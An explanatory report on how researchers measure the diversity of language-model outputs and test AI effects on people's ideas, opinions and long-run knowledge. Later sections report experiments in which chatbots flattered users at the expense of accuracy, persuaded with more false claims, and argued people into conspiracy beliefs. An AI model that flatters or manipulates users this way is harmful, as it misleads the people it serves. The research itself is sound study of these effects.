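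The evaluator can give the same questions to a colleague who hasn't seen any model's answers, then add her answers to the table as if they came from another model. Even if she makes more mistakes than C, she may catch more of the 45 errors on which A and B agree.

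## Measuring the range of claims and arguments a model offers

Counting shared errors works only for questions with a known right answer. A question about the French Revolution, or about how to reduce homelessness, can have many good answers, and a community learns more if its members don't all receive the same one from a chatbot. For such questions, researchers measure output diversity, the range of distinct claims or arguments a model gives across many answers on one topic.

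### Turning answers into a score

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, developed a method that counts claims. It has five steps.

1. Generate answers. The researchers put each topic into the same 200 prompt templates, such as a request for an essay about it.
2. Split the answers. A language model breaks each answer into single claims, three sentences at a time.
3. Group equivalent claims. Two claims belong together if each implies the other, which a smaller language model judges.
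4. Equalise coverage, so that every sample is equally complete.
5. Compute Hill–Shannon diversity, a measure that ecologists use for the variety of species in a habitat.

Coverage is an estimate of how much of what a model tends to say is already in the sample. It is based mainly on the claims that appear only once. If 100 of 1,000 claims appear only once, about one in ten further claims would be new, so coverage is about 90%. Comparing samples of equal size would understate the range of a more varied model, because its sample would be missing more of its rare claims. The researchers therefore remove claims at random from each sample until its coverage matches that of the sample with the lowest coverage.

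If p is the share of claims that fall into each group, then

Hill–Shannon diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The sum in this formula is the entropy of the shares, and its exponential is the number of equally common claims that would have the same entropy. Suppose a model makes four claims with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first adds 0.250 to the entropy and each of the others adds 0.230, for a total of 0.940. Since exp(0.940) is about 2.6, the model's claims are as varied as about 2.6 equally common claims.

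| Shares of the claims | Different claims | Hill–Shannon diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 4 | 1.2 |

A plain count gives 4 in every row, even though a reader of the third model's answers would almost always see the same claim. The score also has a convenient scale, because a model that scores 20 is twice as varied as one that scores 10.

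### More varied than before, but less than a web search

Wright and colleagues tested 27 models, released between November 2022 and August 2025, on 155 topics. Thirty topics were general, such as nuclear weapons and marriage, and the rest were people and events from 12 countries. The models answered both from memory and with retrieval, which produced 1.7 million answers and 70 million claims. For comparison, the researchers searched Google for each topic's name alone and took the top 40 results.

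Diversity rose over the three years in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. But no model reached the search baseline. Search averaged 3,110, which is 18.7% higher than the 2,621 averaged by GPT-5, the most diverse model. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) says GPT-5 was 18.7% less diverse than search, but the correct figure is about 16%. The real gap is probably wider than either number, because the search samples were often less complete than the models' and the researchers could not correct for this.

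The comparison matters for a population, in which thousands of people each read one or two web pages or chatbot answers about K-pop and may later talk to one another. It matters less for an individual, who wouldn't read 40 pages or 200 answers. The comparison stops at August 2025, and later models may have closed the gap.

Retrieval raised the average score from about 940 to about 1,600. Scores fell as models got larger, with small models about 220 points above medium ones and large models about 190 points below them. OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of its models, so this comparison covers only open models. Newer models also tended to score higher, so a new, bigger system won't necessarily offer users less variety.

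Retrieval helped most with general topics and with topics from a few countries, including the United States, India and France. Across the country groups, the gain from retrieval correlated at 0.73 with the diversity of the search results the models received. The researchers ran their searches from the United States, which may explain why the sources for some countries' topics were poorer.

To see whose knowledge the models had learned, Wright and colleagues matched claims the models made from memory to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local languages of eight countries. For five of the countries, the answers reflected a significantly wider range of claims from the English articles than from the local-language ones. The local-language articles were not significantly better represented for any country. The models answered in English, so someone who asks in Korean about the Gwangju uprising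 might get a different mix of claims.

### Why another measure finds sameness

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, selected 100 of the requests and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts about similar things. The similarity of two lists is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

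In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

Much of the conflict with Wright and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. When they applied the similarity measure to their own answers, most of the rise over time disappeared, as did the effects of retrieval and model size. Embeddings miss differences that matter to readers. For example, a sentence that calls Claude Shannon the father of information theory has a similarity of 0.94 to one that denies it. The tasks also differ. A model could learn to report more facts about the Berlin Wall and still write the same slogan for every phone case.

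Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argued that a similarity of 0.8 is weaker evidence of repetition than it seems. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a tone. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs of the original answers exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they still show some repetition that the shared request doesn't explain. In one version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the unrelated pairs as only a guide to the scale.

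Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model identify what each metaphor compared time to. The river appeared in 90% of the 2,150 original answers and 81% of 750 answers from newer models. The newer answers had as much variety as 6.2 equally common comparisons, measured by the exponential of the entropy. But 132 of them listed several metaphors for the user to choose from. Among the 617 that gave a single metaphor, the figure was only 1.9, so a reader who wants just one gets far less variety than you would expect from the overall score.

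Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. Comparing time to a river goes back to Heraclitus, and human writers might repeat it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded the responses because they suspected AI systems had written most of them.

### Comparing models with human writers

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by using published essays. They took 1,039 contributions to 195 debates from a *New York Times* series that ended in 2018, and 448 contributions to 61 forums in the *Boston Review*. They had five models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax) write 23,381 essays on the same questions.

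A language model extracted each essay's main argument and supporting reasons, then judged whether any two substantially overlapped. An argument counts as unique if no other argument in a sample of the same size overlaps with it. The table shows the results when the models received only the question.

| Share that is unique | Human writers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
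| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting reasons, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting reasons, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models generated the argument that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument. Others wrote about religious purification, or about how ideas of hygiene differ between societies.

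The gap in main arguments probably overstates how much models differ from ordinary people. Editors invited these writers, presumably in part because they would disagree. Kim, Chang and colleagues also kept only one representative main argument per model for each debate, which removed any rarer arguments the model produced. The editors' choice of writers matters less for supporting reasons, because that comparison covers essays that share a main argument. Even in those essays, the human writers' reasons varied far more than the models' did.

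When the researchers asked for diverse essays, a typical model recovered only about half of the distinct human arguments. The five models together recovered 74%. They recovered nearly all the arguments that several people had made, but only 68% of those that a single person had made. They also produced many arguments that no human contributor had raised. Some of these may be valuable, but the researchers didn't assess their quality.

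The models' reasons were still less varied than people's when the models were given a personal point of view to write from. In another test, the researchers described a human contributor's background, tone and main argument, and asked a model to write from that person's perspective. Across contributors, 18% of the model's supporting reasons were unique, less than half the human figure. People more often named a case or a concrete measure, such as bicycle lanes with a physical barrier, while the models tended to give general principles that few readers would dispute.

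### Which topics gain and which disappear

A climate ministry cannot tell from a total score whether an assistant has stopped mentioning nuclear power. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) therefore measured how often models mention particular solutions. It compared base models, which have had only pre-training, with the same models after post-training, which includes training on example answers and preference tuning.

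Models from eight open families answered 64 versions of a question about the best way to deal with climate change, 50 times each. The researchers sorted the solutions into 48 topics. Post-training made models much more likely to mention renewable energy, especially larger models, whose odds of mentioning it were about 45 times those of the base models. The frequency rises by a smaller factor than the odds. For example, if a base model mentions renewable energy in 20% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 raises this to about 92%.

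On climate, post-training made social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy rarer. But the commercial models in the study, which included Claude Haiku and GPT-5-Nano, mentioned nuclear energy much more often than the open post-trained ones did. On poverty and homelessness, post-training favoured retraining workers and a universal basic income over rental and pension reforms. A basic income isn't a technical fix, so the preference for technology over social change in the climate answers is not general.

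Some prompts required the best "concrete" solution in one sentence. That wording rules out a list and probably favours solar panels over a new economic system. It can't explain the whole difference, though, because the base models received the same prompts.

This study's results are compatible with the rise in diversity that Wright and colleagues reported. Wright and colleagues compared successive finished models, while Peter and colleagues compared each model before and after post-training. A new model can lose variety in post-training and still end up more varied than the model it replaces. In both studies, larger models tended to be narrower.

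### Why outputs become narrow

Narrowing can begin with the training text. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) points to gaps and biases in the text developers collect, and adds that models generally fail to reproduce even the variety in that text. The English tilt that Wright and colleagues found fits this explanation, because a claim made only in Amharic sources is unlikely to appear in an English answer. But the researchers did not inspect the training text, so the link is an inference.

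Researchers most often attribute the narrowing of a model's answers to preference tuning. Tuning can have this effect even if raters only slightly prefer answers that feel familiar. Suppose a model gives three equally good answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Under common simplifying assumptions, tuning on a preference for typical answers raises each share to some power, then rescales the shares to total 100%. If the power is 3, the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%, and Hill–Shannon diversity falls from 2.8 to 1.9, even though no rater judged the second or third answer to be wrong.

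Several kinds of evidence support this account. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which raters favoured answers to which a base model assigned higher probability, even when the answers were matched for correctness. Its own experiments show that training on example answers does not always narrow a model's output, and can leave it more varied than the examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study that separated the stages of post-training and found that training on examples preserved diversity, while preference tuning reduced it. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of base and finished models, which can't show which stage reduced diversity.

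Kim, Chang and colleagues gave six automatic evaluators pairs of essays, one with an argument that other essays shared and one with a unique argument. The evaluators preferred the shared argument in about 59% to 75% of debates. Two of the six were reward models, programs that developers train on human preferences and can use in place of human raters. Training a language model to score well with such a program could make common arguments even more common. However, an evaluator that scored only the quality of the argument had the same preference, so common arguments may also be somewhat better on average.

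Jiang and colleagues found a related weakness in reward models, using 31,250 human ratings, 25 for each item. The models' scores tracked the human ratings less closely when people judged the answers about equally good or disagreed about which was better. When a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, it trains a language model to drop the other.

Particular training examples can also cause repetitive output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Few other explanations identify the exact texts responsible. Developers rarely publish such data, which is one reason nobody has established why different companies' models resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data sources or training on other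 models' output as possible causes, but leave the question open.

The effect of model size has no firm explanation either. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more and so repeat the same well-learned passages, but they did not test this.

### What a diversity score misses

A model can easily raise its diversity score by making things up. Suppose one model makes ten true claims equally often, which gives it a score of 10. Another makes the same ten claims 90% of the time and twenty different false claims the other 10% of the time. Its score is nearly 15. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that readers should consider diversity together with accuracy, but their score does not separate true claims from false ones. Small models might therefore score higher partly because they make more mistakes. Errors could also raise the search baseline's score, since web pages contain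 many of them.

A strict grouping method can count one fact several times when it is worded differently. Wright and colleagues found that about 14% of the ungrouped claims they tested against a group should have belonged to it. GPT-5's score of 2,621 is therefore useful for comparing models but is not a count of separate facts.

A looser method can count new wording as new ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, one embedding measure of diversity more than tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. The most common idea's share did fall somewhat, so the instruction may have changed the ideas as well as the style.

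Agreement can also be a merit. If a thousand answers all give 1989 as the year the Berlin Wall fell, nobody should try to make them more varied. Even on a contested question, models' answers may agree because one argument is better than the rest. Diversity scores can't distinguish this from a tendency learned in training. Peter and colleagues say that variety for its own sake should not be the goal, because post-training also removes toxic text and mistakes. They had to draw on climate policy research to argue that the missing climate solutions matter.

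Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, propose measuring how much of the range of valid answers a model covers. An evaluator first decides what makes an answer valid, then lists the valid answers, or types of answer if there are too many to list. Made-up answers and rewordings of earlier answers don't raise the score. If a question has only one right answer, a model that gives it has full coverage.

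Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but when researchers asked leading models for a proof ten times each, they got only Euclid's. This doesn't hurt a student who needs just one proof, but a student who wants to learn different techniques would be better off with several, and so would a class whose members plan to compare what they found.

The researchers also asked ten models to write about well-known members of various professions. In ten attempts at the same prompt, a model named between 1.9 and 4 different valid people on average. When writing about a physicist, the models most often chose Einstein. Together, the models named between 2% and 24% of the people on Wikipedia's lists, depending on the profession. Full coverage would be a strange target, because Wikipedia lists many physicists whom few readers would call famous. The lists also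 have gaps and biases, so the percentage depends on a judgment someone made before the test.

Kirsten and colleagues distinguish accessible diversity, which users get by asking normally, from latent diversity, which appears when an evaluator keeps asking for new answers and rules out the old ones. In the worst case, a model's accessible diversity was only a hundredth of its latent diversity. When pressed for more answers, some models ran out of real names and began to give invalid ones.

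An agency can use the same distinction to find out why its assistant's answers are narrow. It might ask the assistant 50 times what could explain falling school attendance, and have a specialist mark which explanations are valid. It would then ask for further explanations until no new valid ones appear. If the list grows much longer, the assistant could produce the explanations but did not offer them at first, and changing its instructions may help. If the list stays short but the specialist can name other valid explanations, the agency needs better sources or another model. If most of the added explanations are made up, asking the assistant for more variety will make its answers worse.

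## Testing what AI use does to people's ideas and opinions

A chatbot that gives everyone the same few arguments does little harm if people ignore them or add better ones of their own. Researchers have to run experiments on people to find out whether this happens. Some test whether users' ideas and writing become more alike, and others test whether users' opinions change.

### Better stories that resemble one another

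Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote without AI. A second group could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had access to AI.

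Stories by writers who could request five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories written without AI. The usefulness score included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story. Writers who had done poorly on a creativity test gained the most, and those who had done best gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea brought a story 0.87 points closer to the average of the others, and access to five brought it 0.72 points closer. Scores for stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. This doesn't mean that the stories were 10.7% more alike. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with AI while the stories as a group become less varied. The two firms that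 bought the same hiring algorithm were in a similar position.

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, studied essays instead of stories. They hired 38 writers, who wrote 300 essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. Each writer completed one or more sessions, writing one essay without help, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. The writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions they requested, and each model wrote roughly a third of the text in the essays it was used for.

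The average overlap between the main points of two essays on the same topic was 0.154 without help, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT result differed significantly from the others. Because the two models contributed about equally to the essays, this supports the view that preference tuning narrows what models write. The words the writers added themselves remained as varied as before, so the loss of variety came from the model text they accepted.

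The significance test treated the 300 essays as independent, although 38 people wrote them and each essay's score depends on the others, so the difference is less certain than the test suggests. Developers have since replaced the models used in both experiments, and neither experiment examined what people wrote afterwards without AI.

### How large the effect is on average

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* and found a small but statistically significant homogenizing effect. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of d = 0.334, meaning the average similarity of AI-assisted work was about a third of a standard deviation higher than that of unassisted work. If the scores follow a bell curve, there is a 59% chance that a random AI-assisted piece resembles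 its group more than a random unassisted piece resembles its own, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found a much larger loss of diversity, with an effect of 0.86, which corresponds to 73%. It also found that people with AI produced somewhat more creative work than people without it, by 0.27 standard deviations. Its 28 studies and 8,214 participants were spread over three questions, while the newer analysis deals only with homogenization and includes later studies, so the newer estimate is probably the better guide. The gap between the two estimates still shows that the average depends heavily on which experiments researchers include.

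How much AI use makes people's ideas more alike also depends on the task. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. This is worrying for collective inquiry because committees and research groups mostly work on defined problems.

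De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI. Some of the studies gave participants a new creative task after their first session with a model, and their ideas were still more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary because it comes from only a few studies.

### When AI ideas add variety

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) found the opposite effect. They asked 844 volunteers to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tire or a shoe. Each person ranked six example ideas and then added one. The control group's examples all came from earlier participants, while other groups' examples included a few or many ideas from ChatGPT. Each new idea became an example for the next participants, in chains of 20.

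Groups that saw many AI ideas produced a more varied pool of ideas than the control group. Two ideas from such a group were further apart than two ideas from the control group about 63% to 66% of the time (a Cliff's delta of 0.26 to 0.31). Their ideas were no more creative on average. Labelling the AI ideas as AI-generated made no overall difference.

The most likely explanation is that members of the control group saw one another's ideas, and their own ideas grew more alike as the chain went on. Ideas from outside interrupted this convergence. The studies in de Rooij and Biskjaer's analysis compared AI users with people working alone, who had nobody to copy. Ashkinaze and colleagues also merely showed people AI ideas, whereas Doshi and Hauser let writers request a starting point for their own story. AI ideas can therefore narrow the range of ideas among people who would otherwise work alone,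 and widen it in groups whose members already imitate one another.

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) supports a similar conclusion. AI-only groups did better than people at first, but their output became less diverse over time. Mixed groups of people and AI agents started lower but gradually improved, and kept more of their diversity.

AI's effect on the diversity of ideas also depends on the stage at which people use it. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people wrote metaphors. The metaphors as a group were less varied when AI supplied the ideas, but not when people had the ideas and AI polished the wording. If this holds for other tasks, an organisation that wants varied proposals could ban AI from the first draft and allow it in the second. But metaphors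 are very short, and a model polishing a long argument has more chances to replace a reason with a more familiar one.

### What happens outside the laboratory

An experiment gives AI to everyone in one group and to nobody in another, but in a real community only some people use the same assistant. If 10% of people use it, 1% of all pairs consist of two users, rising to 25% of pairs at 50% adoption and 81% at 90% adoption. If only these pairs become more alike, the community's loss of variety will be barely noticeable at first, and most of it will come late. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports a gradual loss of this kind, in which collective diversity falls as more users adopt the same AI agent, while the quality of individual work rises.

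College applications give some evidence from ordinary use. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* analyses 372,793 essays from four US universities. After ChatGPT's release, the essays used more varied words but expressed more similar ideas. Raters still judged the later essays more creative, and an admissions officer reading them one by one could easily miss the convergence. Comparing years can't rule out the effects of other changes, such as who applied or what the universities asked, but controlled experiments in the same project also linked the pattern to AI use.

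AI rewriting mainly affects style. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release, describes a study of more than 880,000 texts in which Zhivar Sourati and colleagues also had three older models rewrite thousands of human texts. Rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. In 87% of cases, the original and the new version had a meaning-similarity score above 0.95. A high score does not prove that an argument stayed the same, however, because a sentence and its denial scored 0.94 on another measure of this kind.

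Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) reviewed research on whether models standardize language, perspectives and ways of reasoning in an opinion piece, *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*. They argue that models differ from earlier technologies because they do more than store or deliver information. A student who learns a method from a book still has to adapt and apply it herself, whereas a model can produce the whole chain of reasoning for her.

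Their evidence is strongest on language and weakest on reasoning, where much of it concerns what models produce or what people do in a single session. They cite Hong and Page's simulation as showing that groups of people who reason differently "consistently outperform" groups of the ablest individuals, but the simulation can't support a claim that broad. They accept that some standardization helps people coordinate. They also call for studies that follow users over time, without which nobody can tell whether a writer who uses AI for years loses the habit of thinking differently or merely saves time on routine text.

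### Persuasion by writing assistants and chatbots

Ideas can converge without anyone intending it, but a model that favours one side of a question can also change what people believe. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* by asking 1,506 people online to write a post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone, while the others received suggestions from a model that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. Those who received suggestions were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the model's side. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani note that the participants' own opinions in a later survey moved in the same direction. The survey came right after the writing, so the experiment can't show how long the change lasted. The suggestions also appeared as help with people's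 own sentences, which makes them harder to recognise as persuasion.

Later studies let people debate openly with a chatbot. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Compared with a control group, a persuasive conversation moved people's agreement with a statement by about 9 points on average on a 100-point scale, and the most persuasive setup moved it by about 16. Roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month.

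Tailoring messages to the individual did little to make a chatbot more persuasive, though many people worry about chatbots exploiting what they know about them. Training a model specifically to persuade, or instructing it to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, had a much larger effect. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to produce more false claims. These systems would therefore mislead users who judge a debate by how many specific facts each side offers, normally a sensible approach.

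Opinions about candidates can be harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) studied the 2024 US presidential election. After talking with a model that argued for Harris, likely Trump voters moved about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. The experiments measured stated preferences, not how people voted.

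Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders rather than with no persuasion at all. In four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, which are better evidence of persuasion than survey ratings. But canvassers usually talk to people in person or by telephone, so in a typed conversation they couldn't use their voice, their facial expressions or much of what they had practiced.

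All these experiments recruited volunteers, and most kept them in conversation with a system instructed to persuade them. Ordinary users can close the window after one message, and most aren't looking for a political argument. But someone may consult the same assistant every day for years. A short experiment may therefore overstate the effect of a single conversation and not measure the cumulative effect of many. The available data showed no clear shift towards the models' answers among Metaculus forecasters, who had good reasons to trust their own judgment.

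The effect on a community also depends on whether everybody hears the same side. Two parties with equally persuasive chatbots may partly cancel each other out, as their advertisements do now. A slight bias in a widely used assistant has no opposing influence to offset it, and its effect on each user could be too small to notice.

### Dialogues that reduced belief in conspiracy theories

A system that can persuade people can also correct their mistaken beliefs. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to refute that evidence in a three-round conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with the same model.

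Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction showed no sign of fading two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false. The drop in belief counts against the idea that people in an echo chamber always take contrary evidence as confirmation of what they already think. But it doesn't refute Nguyen's account, because the people who distrust outsiders most may also be the least likely to join a university study and listen to a chatbot.

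In follow-up studies, researchers tested why the conversations worked. When they told the model not to use facts and evidence, most of the effect disappeared. The conversations worked about as well when participants believed they were talking to a human expert. Both findings suggest that the content of the answers mattered more than any trust in a machine. The model could respond to the evidence each believer found convincing, which a general fact-checking article can't do.

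But the same method can increase belief in conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. When told to argue for the theory, GPT-4o raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. A later corrective conversation reversed the increase. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, so requiring accuracy seems to restrict the harmful use more than the helpful one. A developer can impose that requirement on its own product, but not on a model that someone else runs.

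### Flattery and more extreme attitudes

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) tested how it affects opinions in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Short conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them left people with more extreme and more certain views, and chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased, but considered the disagreeing one highly biased. The agreeable chatbot's one-sided selection of facts made views more extreme, while its compliments mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

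Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found something similar for personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who received sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who received non-sycophantic advice. They also rated the answers more highly and were more willing to use the system again. Developers therefore can't detect this fault from user ratings, and may well make it worse by training on them.

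In both cases, researchers set up the sycophantic behaviour for the experiment, and its strength varies between versions of everyday products. The conversations were short and researchers measured only immediate changes, so it remains unclear whether the effects would build up over months of agreement or whether users would get bored with it.

An experiment that reports only averages can miss the polarizing effect of a sycophantic chatbot. Suppose half of a group rate a policy at 30 out of 100 and half rate it at 70. After talking to a chatbot that agrees with everyone, they rate it at 20 and 80. The average is still 50, but the two halves are now 60 points apart instead of 40. A persuasive chatbot that raised everyone's rating by 10 points would change the average but not the gap. Sycophancy may increase the diversity of opinions in a community while making its members less willing to learn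 from one another.

### Designing a test

An organisation can run such an experiment itself. Suppose a city wants residents to propose improvements to its bus service and plans to offer them an AI assistant. It could first test the assistant on 450 residents, split into three groups of 150. One group has no AI, another can use it from the start, and the third has to write down ideas for ten minutes before opening it. The no-AI group should still have whatever residents would use without the assistant, such as web search, so that the test compares the city's real options. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) uses a different design, comparing writing without AI, with one general assistant and with two specialised ones.

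Before anyone uses the assistant, all participants should record their opinions, how certain they are and the reasons they can give. These records show whose opinions changed and make the test more precise. If opinions before and after correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers removes 64% of the variance, so the city needs only about 36% as many people to detect the same change in opinion. Asking beforehand may make some people stick to what they said, but the city can reduce this effect by asking a week earlier, among other questions.

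A computer should then assign people to the groups at random. If the city let residents choose, those who picked AI might already think differently from those who refused it. People who share an office or a household should go into the same group, or they will pass on ideas they got from the assistant. The city must also ensure that the no-AI group works without AI, which may require a supervised room. Suspected AI use spoiled an earlier attempt by Schaeffer and colleagues to collect human answers online.

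The number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect the city wants to detect. For a standard test with an 80% chance of finding a real difference, an effect of 0.334 requires about 140 people per group, while 0.86 requires only about 21. These are minimum figures because similarity scores within a group depend on one another. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, but those pairs overlap, so they don't count as 4,950 independent observations. A permutation test accounts for this by repeatedly shuffling people between groups at random and recalculating the difference each time. If shuffling seldom produces a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

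The city needs to measure the proposals' quality and their similarity to one another. Raters who don't know which group a proposal came from should score its quality, because writers are poor judges of their own work. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the writers' own ratings showed no difference between stories written with and without AI. To measure similarity, the city can compare each proposal with all the others from the same group, as Padmakumar and He did with essays on the same topic. It should also have readers sort the proposals by their main idea, since the admissions essays show that differently worded texts can contain similar ideas.

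The instructions and rewards in a test should also resemble the real situation. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which writers worked either with GPT-5 mini or without AI. Half were rewarded for quality and half for originality. A test that rewards only quality may encourage people to accept the assistant's first good suggestion.

A month later, everyone should answer a new question without AI and state their opinions on the original question again. Some people won't return, and a smaller group will usually produce fewer distinct ideas. Kim and colleagues adjust for this by calculating the chance that an argument would have no match in a sample of fixed size. For instance, if an argument matches three of the nine others in a group, it has a 12% chance of being unique in a sample of five. This makes the counts comparable, but it doesn't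 correct for differences between the people who dropped out and those who stayed, so the city should also report how many left each group.

The results, adjusted to the same sample size, might look like this.

| | No AI | AI from the start | Own ideas first, then AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality (out of 10) | 5.8 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Distinct proposals | 52 | 31 | 47 |
| Distinct proposals a month later, without AI | 50 | 42 | 49 |

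In this invented case, using AI from the start improves the average proposal but reduces the number of distinct ideas from 52 to 31, and a gap of eight ideas remains after people stop using the assistant. Asking people to think before they use AI keeps nearly all of the improvement and most of the variety. Before the city adopts that rule, it should compare the best ten proposals from each group, because it can afford to carry out only a few, and variety helps only if some of the unusual ideas are good.

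## Checking whether knowledge narrows over time

The city's experiment ends after a month, but knowledge could narrow over years. If people rely on a source that leaves out rare ideas, their own writing will tend to leave them out too, and later readers and models will learn from that writing. In knowledge collapse, the knowledge in circulation keeps narrowing because people reach it through an intermediary that leaves some of it out. In model collapse, the models themselves lose rare content first and quality later, because developers repeatedly train them on model output. Each can happen without the other, since people can lose touch with knowledge that models still contain, and a model can deteriorate while people still read books.

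### A cheap source beside a complete one

People, unlike models, can choose what they learn from, and knowledge should become more valuable as fewer people have it. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, used a simulation to study when this is enough to prevent a collapse.

1. The truth is a bell-shaped curve with long tails. The middle stands for common knowledge and the tails for rare knowledge.
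2. In each round, 25 people can pay for a sample from the whole curve, buy a cheaper sample from an AI system, or do neither. The AI samples come only from the middle, within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre.
3. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge. People earn more if their samples bring public knowledge closer to the truth.
4. They judge what each source is worth from the rewards in earlier rounds.
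5. Every ten rounds a new generation takes over. It assumes that the public knowledge it inherits covers the full range, so both sources shrink to fit.

Peterson measured how far public knowledge was from the truth, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when the AI source cost as much as the full source, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when it was half the price. His headline result is that a 20% discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount. He reports 3.2 times for the half-price source, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.

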